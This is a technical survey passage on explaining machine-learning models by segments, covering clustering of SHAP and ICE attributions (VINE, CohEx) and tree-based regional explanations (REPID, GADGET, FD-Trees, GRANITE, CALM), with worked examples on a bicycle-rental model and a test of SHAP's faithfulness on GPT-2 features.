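| Gene activity in tumours | 6 immune subtypes | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The brain scans gave the weakest result, perhaps because age is continuous, with no natural gaps between the four groups. The other three gains are large, and they show that a model's attributions can carry information about groups even when the model was not given group labels in training, at least when the groups differ in ways that help with its training task.

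### VINE clusters curves

Britton's VINE applies the same approach to ICE curves, one feature at a time. It groups the curves by hierarchical clustering, the method DLIME uses on inputs. It compares the curves' slopes because comparing their heights produced groups that looked clearly wrong. In the rental model, the temperature curves have one slope on working days and another at weekends, so VINE's clusters would capture this difference, which the averaged SHAP values hide.

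To describe a cluster, VINE fits a decision tree with a single split that separates the cluster's members from all other inputs, which gives a rule such as "not a working day". VINE merges two clusters if their rules use the same feature and direction and their thresholds differ by at most 5% of the feature's range.

On the real bicycle data, VINE found the split between working days and other days in the curve for hour of the day without any hint from the user. It also showed that, for spring days, the model predicted unusually few rentals when the month was set between July and December. This was an artefact, because no spring day falls in those months and the curve therefore described inputs that cannot exist. Britton suggests removing one of the two overlapping features, month or season.

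One of his tests compared VINE's rules with the H-statistic, a standard measure of how strongly two features interact. For example, if VINE splits the curves for temperature by hour, hour should interact strongly with temperature. On three datasets, 61% to 66% of the rules used one of the three features with the strongest interactions, compared with 23% to 30% for features picked at random. The other rules are not necessarily wrong, because an interaction can be strong in a narrow range but weak overall.

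Another test, the "information ceiling", rebuilds each prediction from the curves. For every feature, a program finds the curve whose rule fits the input and reads off the feature's contribution. It then compares the sum of the contributions with the model's actual prediction. VINE came closer than partial dependence curves on all three datasets, and closer than the inputs' own ICE curves on two. Britton suspects that VINE beat the ICE curves because averaging removes instabilities in individual curves. Another possible reason is that adding up ICE curves counts each interaction once for every feature involved.

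The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of inputs, because VINE compares every pair of curves for each feature. Britton warns that datasets of more than 50,000 rows take at least several minutes and may need a lot of memory.

### Clusters of SHAP values depend on the model

Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, compared the clusters they got from a decision tree, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) and a neural network. They used the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of any size and can leave isolated points unassigned.

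The first experiment used 1,500 simulated points with ten features, spread evenly between −5 and 5, so the raw data have no clusters. A point usually belongs to Class 1 if its first two features are both positive, to Class 2 if both are negative, and to Class 3 if their signs differ, which can happen in two ways. For all three models, the SHAP values formed four main clusters, two of them for Class 3, and the signs of the first two features described each cluster neatly.

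The decision tree also produced many small clusters, one for each of its leaves. A tree gives the same output to every input in a leaf, so its attributions form clusters that reflect the model rather than the data.

Images of handwritten digits gave the opposite problem. The most accurate model, a convolutional neural network with 98% test accuracy, had some of the least distinct clusters. Only the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9 were clearly separated, while XGBoost, with 96% accuracy, had clusters for the individual digits. Lin and Fukuyama explain that the network recognises strokes wherever they occur. The same stroke covers different pixels in different images, so two images that the network classifies for the same reason can have very different attributions. Clustering pixel attributions can therefore miss regularities in a model that works with shapes.

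The third dataset covered 2,422 people who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. XGBoost's SHAP values fell into eight clusters, two of which consisted of Alzheimer's patients. In one, a short test of mental function contributed 0.84 on average towards the diagnosis and a dementia rating based on interviews contributed 0.58. In the other, they contributed 0.31 and 0.97. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two groups may benefit from different treatments.

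That hypothesis goes well beyond the evidence. Both scores measure how impaired a patient is, and the clusters only show which score affected the model's prediction more. The neural network's SHAP values did not form such subgroups; they showed a gradual progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. The network was trained on the 737 people with complete records, so the difference may come from the data as well as from the type of model.

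The number of clusters is also a choice. In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Lin and Fukuyama (2025) found that a finer setting on the same kind of simulated data split one of the four main clusters into two, which differed in a minor feature but had otherwise similar explanations. Both settings are valid, but they produce different lists of segments.

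### Similar attributions, distant inputs

The recipe's main flaw is in its last step. Inputs with similar attributions need not lie near each other, so a cluster may have no simple description. Suppose a model of electricity demand adds one unit for each degree below 10°C and one for each degree above 20°C. A day at 0°C and a day at 30°C both get 10 extra units, and temperature has the same SHAP value on both, so a clustering algorithm will put them together. The average attribution is correct for both days, but no single threshold on temperature describes the cluster.

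Interactions cause a related problem for VINE. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, simulated data in which the slope of one feature is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. Describing any of these four groups takes two conditions, but VINE's rules have only one. When set to find two clusters, VINE separated the curves sensibly by the stronger of the two interacting features. When set to find five, it merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves with different slopes. Herbinger et al. also object that VINE fits each rule separately, so the rules can overlap. Their method avoids the description step by splitting the input space directly.

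### What CohEx tries to achieve

Meng and colleagues keep the clustering but change both what defines a segment and how the attributions are calculated. Their method, CohEx, divides the $n$ inputs into segments $G_1, \dots, G_k$. Write $\phi(G_j, x)$ for the list of attributions of input $x$ when the explainer can use only the inputs in $G_j$ as context. For SHAP, the context is the background data. The explanation of a segment is the average

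$$\bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{x \in G_j}\phi(G_j, x)$$

Meng and colleagues want segment-level explanations to have five properties.

**Generalizability** means that the average represents the members of the segment well. The loss is the mean squared distance between the two:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x \in G_j}\lVert \phi(G_j, x) - \bar\phi_j\rVert^2$$

**Conciseness** means few segments. CohEx minimises $L_{\text{gen}}$ plus a penalty for exceeding the number $k^*$ that the analyst asked for:

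$$\lambda\sqrt{\max\left(\frac{k-k^*}{n},\,0\right)}$$

**Disjointness** means that the segments do not overlap in the input space. CohEx guarantees this by giving each segment a centre and assigning every input to the segment whose centre is nearest.

**Locality** means that the explanation of a segment depends only on the model's behaviour inside it. To measure this, Meng and colleagues keep the model's outputs inside the segment and replace each output outside it by a random one with probability $p$. If $\tilde\phi_j$ is the new average, the loss is

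$$L_{\text{loc}}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert\bar\phi_j - \tilde\phi_j\rVert^2\right]$$

**Stability** has two parts. For the segments, the measure is the adjusted Rand index between one run and each of the later runs. This index checks, for every pair of inputs, whether both runs treat the pair in the same way (together or apart). It is 1 for identical segments and about 0 for chance agreement. For the explanations, the measure is how far the average moves when a random input $x$ joins the segment:

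$$L_{\text{stab}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert\bar\phi_j - \bar\phi_{j+x}\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\bar\phi_{j+x}$ is the average after $x$ has joined.

### Leakage from outside the segment

Locality is the property that ordinary averages of SHAP values lack. The two versions of the rental model show this. On working days, both predict $40 + 2x_1$, where $x_1$ is the temperature. They differ only at weekends. The mean absolute SHAP values for the two working days are nevertheless different:

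| Background | Model | Temperature | Type of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four days | Additive | 10 | 15 |
| All four days | With the product term | 15 | 45 |
| Working days only | Additive | 10 | 0 |
| Working days only | With the product term | 10 | 0 |

When the background includes all four days, the weekend predictions affect the explanation of working days. Restricting the background to the segment being explained prevents this. Herbinger and colleagues include the same restriction in their definition of a regional explanation.

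LIME can also leak, because its perturbations may fall outside the segment. Whether leakage is an error depends on the analyst's question, as does the choice of background.

The restriction makes segments and attributions depend on each other, because moving an input from one segment to another changes the background, and with it the attributions that justified the move. CohEx therefore alternates between the two:

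1. Pick $k$ inputs at random as centres and assign every input to the nearest.
2. Recompute every attribution using only the inputs in the same segment, and average them.
3. Search for better centres by adding and removing some, judging each attempt by how similar the attributions are within segments.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss has stopped falling for a set number of rounds.

The program then restarts several times from new random centres and keeps the result with the lowest loss. Meng and colleagues call step 3 "supervised clustering", a term that Lundberg and colleagues use differently. The algorithm in step 3 assigns inputs by distance in the input space and uses the attributions only to evaluate the result.

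The loop isn't guaranteed to converge. In ordinary k-means clustering, the data stay fixed and no step raises the loss. In CohEx, the attributions change whenever the segments do, so a step that looked like an improvement can raise the loss once the program recomputes the attributions. The stopping rule ends the run, but the result may not be the best available. The loop also takes a lot of computation, especially with explainers that need many perturbations, such as KernelSHAP.

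The design still has two weaknesses. Distances in the input space again depend on the units of the features, a problem that clustering on SHAP values had avoided. A region defined as the points closer to one centre than to the other three is connected, but it still has no short description. Meng and colleagues describe the segments afterwards by listing each segment's most unusual features, and leave simpler definitions, such as rules, to future work.

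### How CohEx performed

Meng and colleagues designed the measures and ran the tests themselves. They compared CohEx with VINE, a version of REPID they altered to split on attributions, and a version of CohEx that computes the attributions only once. Every method produced four segments.

For hourly bicycle rentals, they trained an XGBoost model that explained 95% of the variance and used SHAP as the explainer. Lower is better in every column except agreement:

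| Method | Generalizability loss | Locality loss | Agreement between runs | Change when an input joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% | 3.08 |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% | 2.11 |
| One pass | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% | 2.60 |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.10 |

The one-pass version uses the same search for centres, so the drop in locality loss from 3.19 to 0.50 shows the effect of recomputing the attributions. CohEx also produced more detailed explanations, giving more weight to less important features, whereas one feature mostly dominated each segment's explanation with the other methods.

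Some of the gain in locality may come from averaging signed values rather than from better segments. As shown earlier, signed SHAP values average to zero when the whole segment is its own background, and the formula for $\bar\phi_j$ doesn't take absolute values. The averages would then be near zero both before and after the change to the model, so the loss would be small even for poor segments. The reported loss isn't zero, so the values didn't cancel completely. Even so, averaging absolute values would be safer when using CohEx with SHAP, because signed averages may be too close to zero to show which features matter.

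Agreement between runs is only 44%, a serious drawback because a second run on the same data and model gives noticeably different segments. Meng and colleagues blame trial and error in both the search and the recomputing. Since the one-pass version did no better, at 39%, the search for centres seems to be the main cause. REPID's tree has no random step and gave identical segments every time.

The synthetic patients have two features, age and the share of relatives with a disease, and the model is a two-level decision tree. With LIME as the explainer, CohEx had a locality loss of 0.005, compared with 0.016 to 0.030 for the three other methods. Only CohEx found a segment in which family history mattered more than age. LIME gives age the larger score for almost every patient when it uses the whole dataset, so no method that clusters those fixed scores could have found that segment. Reweighting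 the scores with GALE raised the locality losses of VINE and REPID to about 0.10, because GALE draws on the whole dataset.

Using SHAP on the same patients, Meng and colleagues found that VINE and REPID had a generalizability loss of zero, while CohEx had a loss of 0.009. A two-level tree produces only a few different SHAP vectors, so sorting them into four groups is easy. CohEx still had the lowest locality loss, at 0.13 compared with 0.24 to 0.55 for the other methods.

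The last test used 200 images of the digits 7 and 9, a network trained on all ten digits, and DeepLIFT, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. CohEx's locality loss was 0.001, against 0.013 to 0.053 for the other methods. Its explanations also gave less importance to the other eight digits, as an analyst studying only 7s and 9s would want. Every method produced poor, unbalanced segments, and three of VINE's four contained very few images.

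### Building segments on LIME

The results change sharply when the explainer does. This table shows the agreement between runs for every combination that Meng and colleagues tested:

| Data and explainer | VINE | REPID | One pass | CohEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, SHAP | 100% | 100% | 36% | 39% |
| Patients, LIME | 42% | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| Bicycles, SHAP | 80% | 100% | 39% | 44% |
| Bicycles, LIME | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
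| Digits, DeepLIFT | 81% | 100% | 32% | 33% |

The REPID column is the most informative because the method is deterministic once it has the attributions. Its drop from 100% to 47% on patients, and to 1.6% on bicycles, must therefore come from LIME. The zeros for CohEx and its one-pass version are harder to interpret. The index is also exactly zero when one run puts all the inputs into a single segment and the other does not, so those searches may have failed outright. CohEx also lost nearly all of its lead in locality, scoring 0.15 against 0.17 for VINE.

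A simple calculation shows how quickly noise destroys a clustering. Suppose there are two equally large groups whose true attributions are a distance $\Delta$ apart, and LIME adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ along the line between them. Even if the algorithm knows both centres exactly, it misplaces an input whenever the noise carries it past the midpoint. Call the probability of this $e$. Two runs agree on an input if both place it correctly or both misplace it, and for large groups the adjusted Rand index between them works out at about $(1-2e)^4$:

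| Noise $\sigma$ | Inputs misplaced | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta/4$ | 2% | 83% |
| $\Delta/2$ | 16% | 22% |
| $\Delta$ | 31% | 2% |

Averaging within a cluster removes noise from the segment's explanation but can't correct the cluster assignments, so the analyst has to reduce the noise before clustering. Averaging 16 independent LIME runs for each input would cut the noise to a quarter, from the level in the last row of the table to the level in the first, but would take 16 times as much computation. To check whether this is necessary, the analyst can rerun the whole procedure and compute the adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings, which takes little computation.

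LIME can work when the groups are far enough apart. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) generated points with two features, A and B. Only A separated the two classes in one half of the data, and only B did in the other. They converted each LIME explanation into shares of total importance and compared the explanations by their feature rankings. They then clustered the explanations around medoids, which are explanations of actual inputs at the cluster centres.

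The clustering split 2,000 test points into groups of 953 and 1,047. Feature A had 93% of the importance in the first cluster, and feature B had 95% in the second. When A was the useful feature for 75% of the points, its cluster held 72% of them all. Matching sizes don't prove that each cluster contains the right points, but the importances also fit. This was an easy case because nearly all the importance moves from one feature to the other. The bicycle model has many more features, and its segments differ more subtly.

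More perturbations would not fully align LIME's clusters with the model, because tabular LIME bins feature values. Apart from noise, a boundary between two clusters can only run along bin edges. If the model's behaviour changes at 22 degrees and the nearest bin edge is at 20, the segment will start at 20 however many times the analyst runs LIME.

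## Splitting the input space where features interact

A cluster of similar attributions may have no short description. A decision tree avoids this problem because the splits that lead to a segment also describe it, for example "working days after 6 a.m.". Several methods published since 2022 choose splits to find segments in which the features barely interact. In such a segment, one curve per feature describes the model almost completely, and explanation methods that produce conflicting results on the whole dataset produce nearly the same results.

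### A model as a sum of effects

Functional decomposition writes a model as a constant, plus an effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple and so on:

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ terms, though many may be zero. If all the interactions are zero, the model is additive.

Many different sets of terms add up to the same model. The usual definition starts from $v(S)$, the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and subtracts whatever smaller sets already account for:

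$$f_S(x) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x)$$

In the rental model with the product term, the output for the 25-degree weekend day is 220. The constant is 115, the temperature effect is 40 and the weekend effect is 45, so the interaction is the remaining 20.

### None, half or all of an interaction

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, use this decomposition to compare SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance. Partial dependence gives an attribution if the analyst reads the curve at the input's own value and subtracts the average prediction. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one feature's values among the inputs and measures how much the model's error grows. Laberge and colleagues measure the change in the prediction instead, so their version also works for a single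 input.

In terms of $v$, partial dependence gives feature $i$ the amount $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, its effect when it joins first. Permutation importance gives it $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, its effect when it joins last. SHAP averages over all orders. For the 25-degree weekend day:

| Method | Share of the interaction | Temperature | Weekend | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | None | 40 | 45 | 85 |
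| SHAP | Half each | 50 | 55 | 105 |
| Permutation | All, for both features | 60 | 65 | 125 |

Only the SHAP values sum to the actual difference of 105. With three features in an interaction, SHAP would assign each feature a third of the interaction, while permutation importance would count the interaction three times.

If the background contains only weekend days, the model is $70 + 6x_1$ and the average prediction is 160. All three methods then attribute 60 to temperature and 0 to the weekend. Laberge and colleagues had already proved GRANITE's rule for these three methods, which is that only interactions can make them differ on the same background data.

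The wider "disagreement problem" is that methods that practitioners treat as interchangeable often rank features differently. Krishna and colleagues found this when they compared six methods. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a definition of an unknown feature, a baseline and a set of perturbations. Partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance meet this condition here, so a disagreement between them points to interactions.

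### A model with a switch

Laberge and colleagues illustrate the idea with five independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_0 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0 \\ x_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $s$ be 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$ and −1 otherwise. The decomposition is then

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s\,x_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}s\,x_2$$

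The switch $x_1$ appears only in the two interactions. It has no effect of its own, because $x_0$ and $x_2$ both average zero. Squaring each method's attributions and averaging over all inputs gives these importances:

| Method | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| SHAP | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Permutation | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Partial dependence gives the switch $x_1$ no importance, while permutation importance gives it as much as each of the other two features. On inputs with $x_1 \ge 0$, the model equals $x_0$, and every method gives $x_0$ an importance of 0.333 and the other features zero. The same holds for $x_2$ on the remaining inputs.

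### Growing the tree

A program has to find the split at $x_1 = 0$ without knowing the formula. FD-Trees, the method of Laberge and colleagues, does this as follows:

1. Draw a sample of $n$ inputs. For every pair of inputs and every feature, compute the prediction for one input with that feature's value taken from the other.
2. List the candidate splits, meaning a feature and a threshold.
3. For each candidate, divide the sample in two. Recompute the effects on each side, using only the inputs on that side as background data, and measure how far the model is from additive there.
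4. Keep the candidate with the lowest total loss.
5. Repeat on each side until a stopping rule applies.

Only step 1 queries the model. The recomputation in step 3 reuses stored predictions, because restricting the background to one side of the split just means leaving out the pairs that involve an input from the other side.

The loss can take several forms. One is the mean squared difference between the model and its additive part:

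$$L(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G}\Bigl(f(x) - f_\emptyset - \sum_i f_i(x_i)\Bigr)^2$$

where $G$ is the region and also supplies the background. For the switch model, some candidate splits give these losses, averaged over all inputs:

| Split | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.167 |
| $x_3$ at 0 | 0.167 |
| $x_1$ at 0.5 | 0.111 |
| $x_0$ at 0 | 0.104 |
| $x_1$ at 0 | 0 |

In Laberge and colleagues' run, the program split at $x_1 = 0.02$. The small error is unsurprising, since the program uses only a finite sample.

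Another loss sums, over all features, the squared gap between each feature's partial dependence and permutation attributions. If the features are independent, this loss counts the variance of each two-way interaction twice and that of each three-way interaction three times, whereas the loss above counts each once.

The difference matters because the tree is greedy: it picks the best split at each step without looking ahead. Suppose the model outputs $x_2$ when $x_0$ and $x_1$ have the same sign, and $-x_2$ otherwise. Splitting on the sign of $x_0$ and then on the sign of $x_1$ removes every interaction. But no single split reduces the first loss, because one split only turns the three-way interaction into two-way interactions with the same total variance. The split on $x_0$ reduces the second loss by a third, so the tree can make that first split.

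Stopping rules limit how much a reader has to take in. GRANITE, a later method, caps the depth of the tree, requires at least 20 inputs per region by default and tries at most 40 thresholds per feature. It then removes splits that reduce the loss too little to justify an extra region. A limit of some kind is needed because a tree that splits until each region holds one input has zero loss but explains nothing.

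### REPID, GADGET, FD-Trees and GRANITE

The four main methods grow their trees in much the same way. They differ in what the loss compares and in which explanations the regions serve:

| Method | What the loss compares | Trees | Explanations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPID | ICE curves of one feature with their regional average | One per feature | Partial dependence |
| GADGET | Effects on single inputs with their regional average, summed over chosen features | One for all chosen features, but a new one for each kind of effect | Partial dependence, accumulated local effects, SHAP |
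| FD-Trees | The model with its additive part, or two attribution methods with each other | One | Partial dependence, SHAP, permutation importance |
| GRANITE | Two explanations that treat interactions, or dependence between features, differently | One per comparison | All of these, and groups of features |

Herbinger and colleagues designed REPID to find regions where the ICE curves of one feature have a similar shape. To keep differences in height from counting as differences in shape, the program shifts each curve so that its average is zero. For feature $j$ and region $G$, the loss is

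$$R_j(G) = \sum_{z}\sum_{i \in G}\bigl(\mathrm{ICE}_i(z) - \mathrm{PD}_G(z)\bigr)^2$$

where both curves have zero mean and $z$ runs over the feature's values in the region. A separate tree for each feature means a separate set of regions for each feature, so the analyst gets no single list of segments.

In GADGET, Herbinger and colleagues add up this loss over several features and grow one tree for all of them. They tested it on a neural network trained on data whose slope in $x_1$ is 3 when $x_3$ is positive and −3 otherwise. GADGET split at $x_3 = -0.003$, which alone removed 99% of the variation between curves.

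When $x_1$ and $x_3$ were strongly correlated, the ICE curves covered combinations of values absent from the network's training data. GADGET can instead use accumulated local effects, which add up small local changes in the model's predictions, computed from actual inputs near each value. It can also use SHAP values, but it must then recompute them after every split. Skipping this step saves time but makes GADGET more likely to miss interactions among three or more features.

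GADGET also includes a test for choosing which features to consider. It shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and measures how much the curves vary when the features have no real relationship to the outcomes. It then excludes features whose curves vary no more than this in the original model.

FD-Trees needs only one tree for partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance. Laberge and colleagues also prove that GADGET's loss for partial dependence measures a lack of additivity. GADGET's regions should therefore make the three methods agree more closely too, although its designers considered only ICE and partial dependence curves.

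GRANITE, by Herbinger and colleagues including Laberge, treats the earlier methods, including the clustering methods VINE and CohEx, as special cases. It also handles differences between explanations that draw the unknown features conditionally and those that draw them unconditionally. In one example, the model contains the terms $X_3 + 2X_4$, and $X_4$ tends to be high when $X_3$ is high. The effect of $X_4$ is $2x_4$ with unconditional draws, but conditional draws add the information $X_4$ carries about $X_3$. Splitting on $X_3$, which has only two values, removes the difference because $X_3$ is then constant in each region.

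### What Effector reports

The Python package Effector applies regional splitting to partial dependence, SHAP and three other kinds of effect. Gkolemis and colleagues built it around three scores. Importance measures how much a feature's average curve moves the prediction, and heterogeneity measures how far the effects on single inputs typically lie from that curve, both in the units of the output. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the sum of the curves reproduces.

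On the bicycle data, the hour of the day has an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96, so its effect varies around the average curve nearly as much as the curve itself varies. Splitting the data by type of day, then splitting days off by temperature and working days by year, lowers the heterogeneity to 55.

Effector accepts a split only if it adds at least one percentage point of explained variance. Splitting the hour curve accounts for 18.7 of the 20 points that regional curves add on these data, and splitting the temperature curve adds 1.1. Splitting the working-day curve by hour would add 5.5 points on its own, but it adds nothing after the hour curve is split, because both splits describe the same interaction. Effector therefore rejects it.

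For 10,000 inputs and five features, computing partial dependence takes about 0.27 seconds, and finding the regions takes about a millisecond more. SHAP takes 10 to 100 times as long.

### Tests against random and ordinary trees

Disagreement between methods can fall even when a tree hasn't found the right regions. All three of Laberge and colleagues' methods measure predictions against the average prediction in the background. Predictions usually vary less in a small region, so the attributions shrink, and so do the gaps between methods. In their tests, even random trees consistently reduced disagreement.

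They therefore used a tree with random splits as one control and, as a stricter one, an ordinary regression tree fitted to the model's output. The regression tree makes predictions within each region as similar as possible, which directly shrinks the attributions. The switch model shows how an ordinary tree can choose the wrong split. The average output is zero on both sides of any threshold for $x_1$, so splitting there first would not reduce the tree's prediction error. The tree would instead start with $x_0$ or $x_2$, which at best lowers the loss from 0.167 to 0.104 and leaves the switch in place.

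The main experiment used six datasets, two types of model (random forests and gradient-boosted trees) and five random seeds, for a total of 60 models. For each model, Laberge and colleagues grew trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 with three losses, 540 trees in all. These trees reduced disagreement significantly more than either control. The ordinary regression trees produced by far the smallest attributions but still left more disagreement. This is good evidence that the method removes interactions and doesn't merely shrink the attributions.

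The choice of loss mattered less. In five of 12 comparisons, the three losses did not differ significantly. In the other seven, the loss that measures the gap between partial dependence and permutation attributions worked best, possibly because it gives extra weight to interactions among many features, which helps a greedy tree make its first split.

### Where the trees split real data

For a random forest trained on the bicycle data, permutation importance ranks the working-day feature second, SHAP ranks it fourth, and partial dependence gives it no importance. The feature works much like the switch in the toy model. In a regional model of the same data, 8 a.m. contributes +246 rentals on working days and −122 on days off. Such differences largely cancel over the day, so the average effect of a working day is small even though the feature changes the whole daily pattern.

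Every FD-Tree that Laberge and colleagues grew on these data split first on whether it was a working day. One tree of depth 2 then separated the early morning from the rest of the day, at 6 a.m. on working days and 9 a.m. on days off. Temperature had little effect in the early-morning regions but a considerable effect later in the day, which was larger on days off.

The methods now agree about the working-day feature only because it is constant in each region, so every method must give it zero importance. The feature now matters through how the regions are defined, so a reader who looks only at the regional rankings would miss the feature that matters most for understanding them. The improved agreement on features such as the hour is more meaningful, because they still vary within a region.

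Other datasets gave similarly readable splits:

- For income predictions from census data, all the trees grown on random forests separated married from unmarried people first. Being older lowered the prediction for married people and raised it for unmarried people.
- For credit defaults at a Taiwanese bank, a late payment in August raised the model's output if the customer paid on time in September and lowered it if the September payment was late too. Laberge and colleagues say that they don't know the data well enough to explain such patterns.
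- For California house prices, the tree divided the map into four regions by latitude and longitude. Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose each fell in a different one.

A simulated robot arm was much harder. The model predicts the distance between the arm's tip and a target from eight joint angles, and each angle interacts with others. With eight regions, the methods agreed in some regions, but in others they still disagreed about the importance of one joint.

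### How much disagreement remains

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on the bicycle data, learning the regions on one part and measuring the disagreement on another. For gradient-boosted trees, the disagreement left after splitting was:

| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
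| Partial dependence with conditional and unconditional draws | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Permutation importance with conditional and unconditional draws | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Neural networks and random forests gave similar figures. Each percentage is the fall relative to the undivided data, not to a random tree, so some of the fall may come simply from the regions being smaller.

If the smooth model $f = x_1x_2$ has independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1, cutting the range of $x_1$ into $K$ equal strips reduces the variance of the interaction to $1/K^2$ of its original value, which is 25% for two strips, 6% for four and 1.6% for eight. This model has no abrupt change, yet its disagreement falls about as fast as in the first row of the table. The percentages therefore can't show whether a tree has found a real boundary in the model. Tree after tree splits first on working days, which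 is better evidence of a real boundary.

Squaring also makes the remaining gaps look smaller than they are. If 4% of the squared disagreement remains, the typical gap between two curves is still a fifth of its original size.

### Limits, and what the authors say about them

**Smooth interactions.** An abrupt switch needs only two regions, but for a smooth interaction such as $f = x_1x_2$, reducing the typical gap to a tenth takes ten regions. If a model has three separate smooth interactions and each needs four regions, a single tree needs $4^3 = 64$. GRANITE acknowledges that it works best when effects change abruptly, so it leaves pairwise interactions alone and splits only to remove interactions among three or more features. On the bicycle data, this gives one split, between working and non-working days, with a surface for hour and temperature on each side.

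Another approach is to split the input space with a separate tree for each feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses such trees to build CALM, a prediction model made of regional curves. In one test, the data contained the smooth interaction $\log|x_2|\,\sin(\pi x_3/2)$. A model with one curve per feature explained 53% of the variance. CALM explained 96% by dividing $x_3$ into four ranges, and a model that fits a full surface for each pair of features explained 97%.

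Laberge and colleagues defend the greedy search as standard practice for decision trees, because there are far too many possible trees to try them all. They suggest that looking several splits ahead might help.

**Unstable splits.** Small changes in the data can change a tree. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) warn in *fmeffects* that subgroups found by repeated splitting have high variance, and suggest accepting only statistically significant splits. Laberge and colleagues regrew their trees ten times on different samples. The first split was extremely stable on the census and bicycle data, but became stable only with larger samples on the other four datasets.

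CALM's trees were fairly stable too. Across 24 datasets with 376 features, refitting on five overlapping parts of the data gave the same tree every time for 71% of the features. That figure includes features whose trees had no splits in any refit, so it probably overstates how well the splits agree.

A feature's regional curve can jump where the tree splits on that feature. Laberge and colleagues warn against mistaking this for a jump in the model, since it appears only because each region has its own background. In CALM the jumps are real, because the regional curves are the model. For example, moving from 6 to 7 a.m. also switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour's own curve doesn't show. CALM's plots mark such places with a dotted line and an arrow.

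The memory needed for the table of stored predictions grows with the square of the sample size. The table has 3.6 million entries for 600 inputs with ten features, and would have about 3.3 billion for all 17,379 records of the bicycle data with 11 features. Laberge and colleagues therefore used samples of 600, and GRANITE used samples of 1,000. GRANITE proposes that future work choose the sample size based on how uncertain the regional explanations are.

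Splitting the input space gives the reader more to go through, because each region has its own ranking and its own curves. Laberge and colleagues consider this necessary for a faithful account of the model. For readers who want a single ranking, they recommend showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side on the whole dataset, so that any differences between them show where features may interact.

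On regression datasets where boosted trees beat a purely additive model, CALM closed 17% of the gap at depth 1, 37% at depth 2 and 49% at depth 3. But the number of interactions a reader had to follow roughly doubled with each level, from 1.9 to 4.5 to 9.6.

In one study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about a bicycle-rental model using CALM's regional curves and 34% using a curve with heatmaps of pairwise interactions. The order of the two formats wasn't balanced across participants, so practice may account for some of the difference. The regional curves are apparently easier to read than heatmaps, but nearly half the answers based on them were still wrong.

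### Is agreement evidence of fidelity?

Laberge and colleagues argue that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance deserve trust only where they agree. They acknowledge that their whole approach assumes more agreement is better, and they mention work that uses disagreement to detect irregularities in a model or its data.

The argument is well founded for these three methods because agreement follows from additivity. In an additive region, the curves are faithful to the model in a strong sense, since their sum equals its output exactly. The loss that compares the model with its additive part measures this fidelity directly. In the switch model, the additive part explains half of the variance on the whole dataset and all of it after the split.

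The argument doesn't extend to rankings. For the 25-degree weekend day, all three methods rank the weekend above temperature, although the interaction is large and each method gives different numbers. The argument also doesn't extend to methods chosen for their popularity, which may agree because they share an approximation or use the same artificial inputs.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, and trained a small neural network on 116 of these features to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranked the features by importance to that small network, and their rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie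 and Al-Moubayed then altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The rankings correlated with these effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods reliably predicted the direction of the change.

Some of this shortfall may arise because the methods explained the small network while the experiment measured GPT-2, and the two may use the features differently. Even so, the result shows that three methods can agree fairly well with each other while all of them are poor guides to what a feature does.

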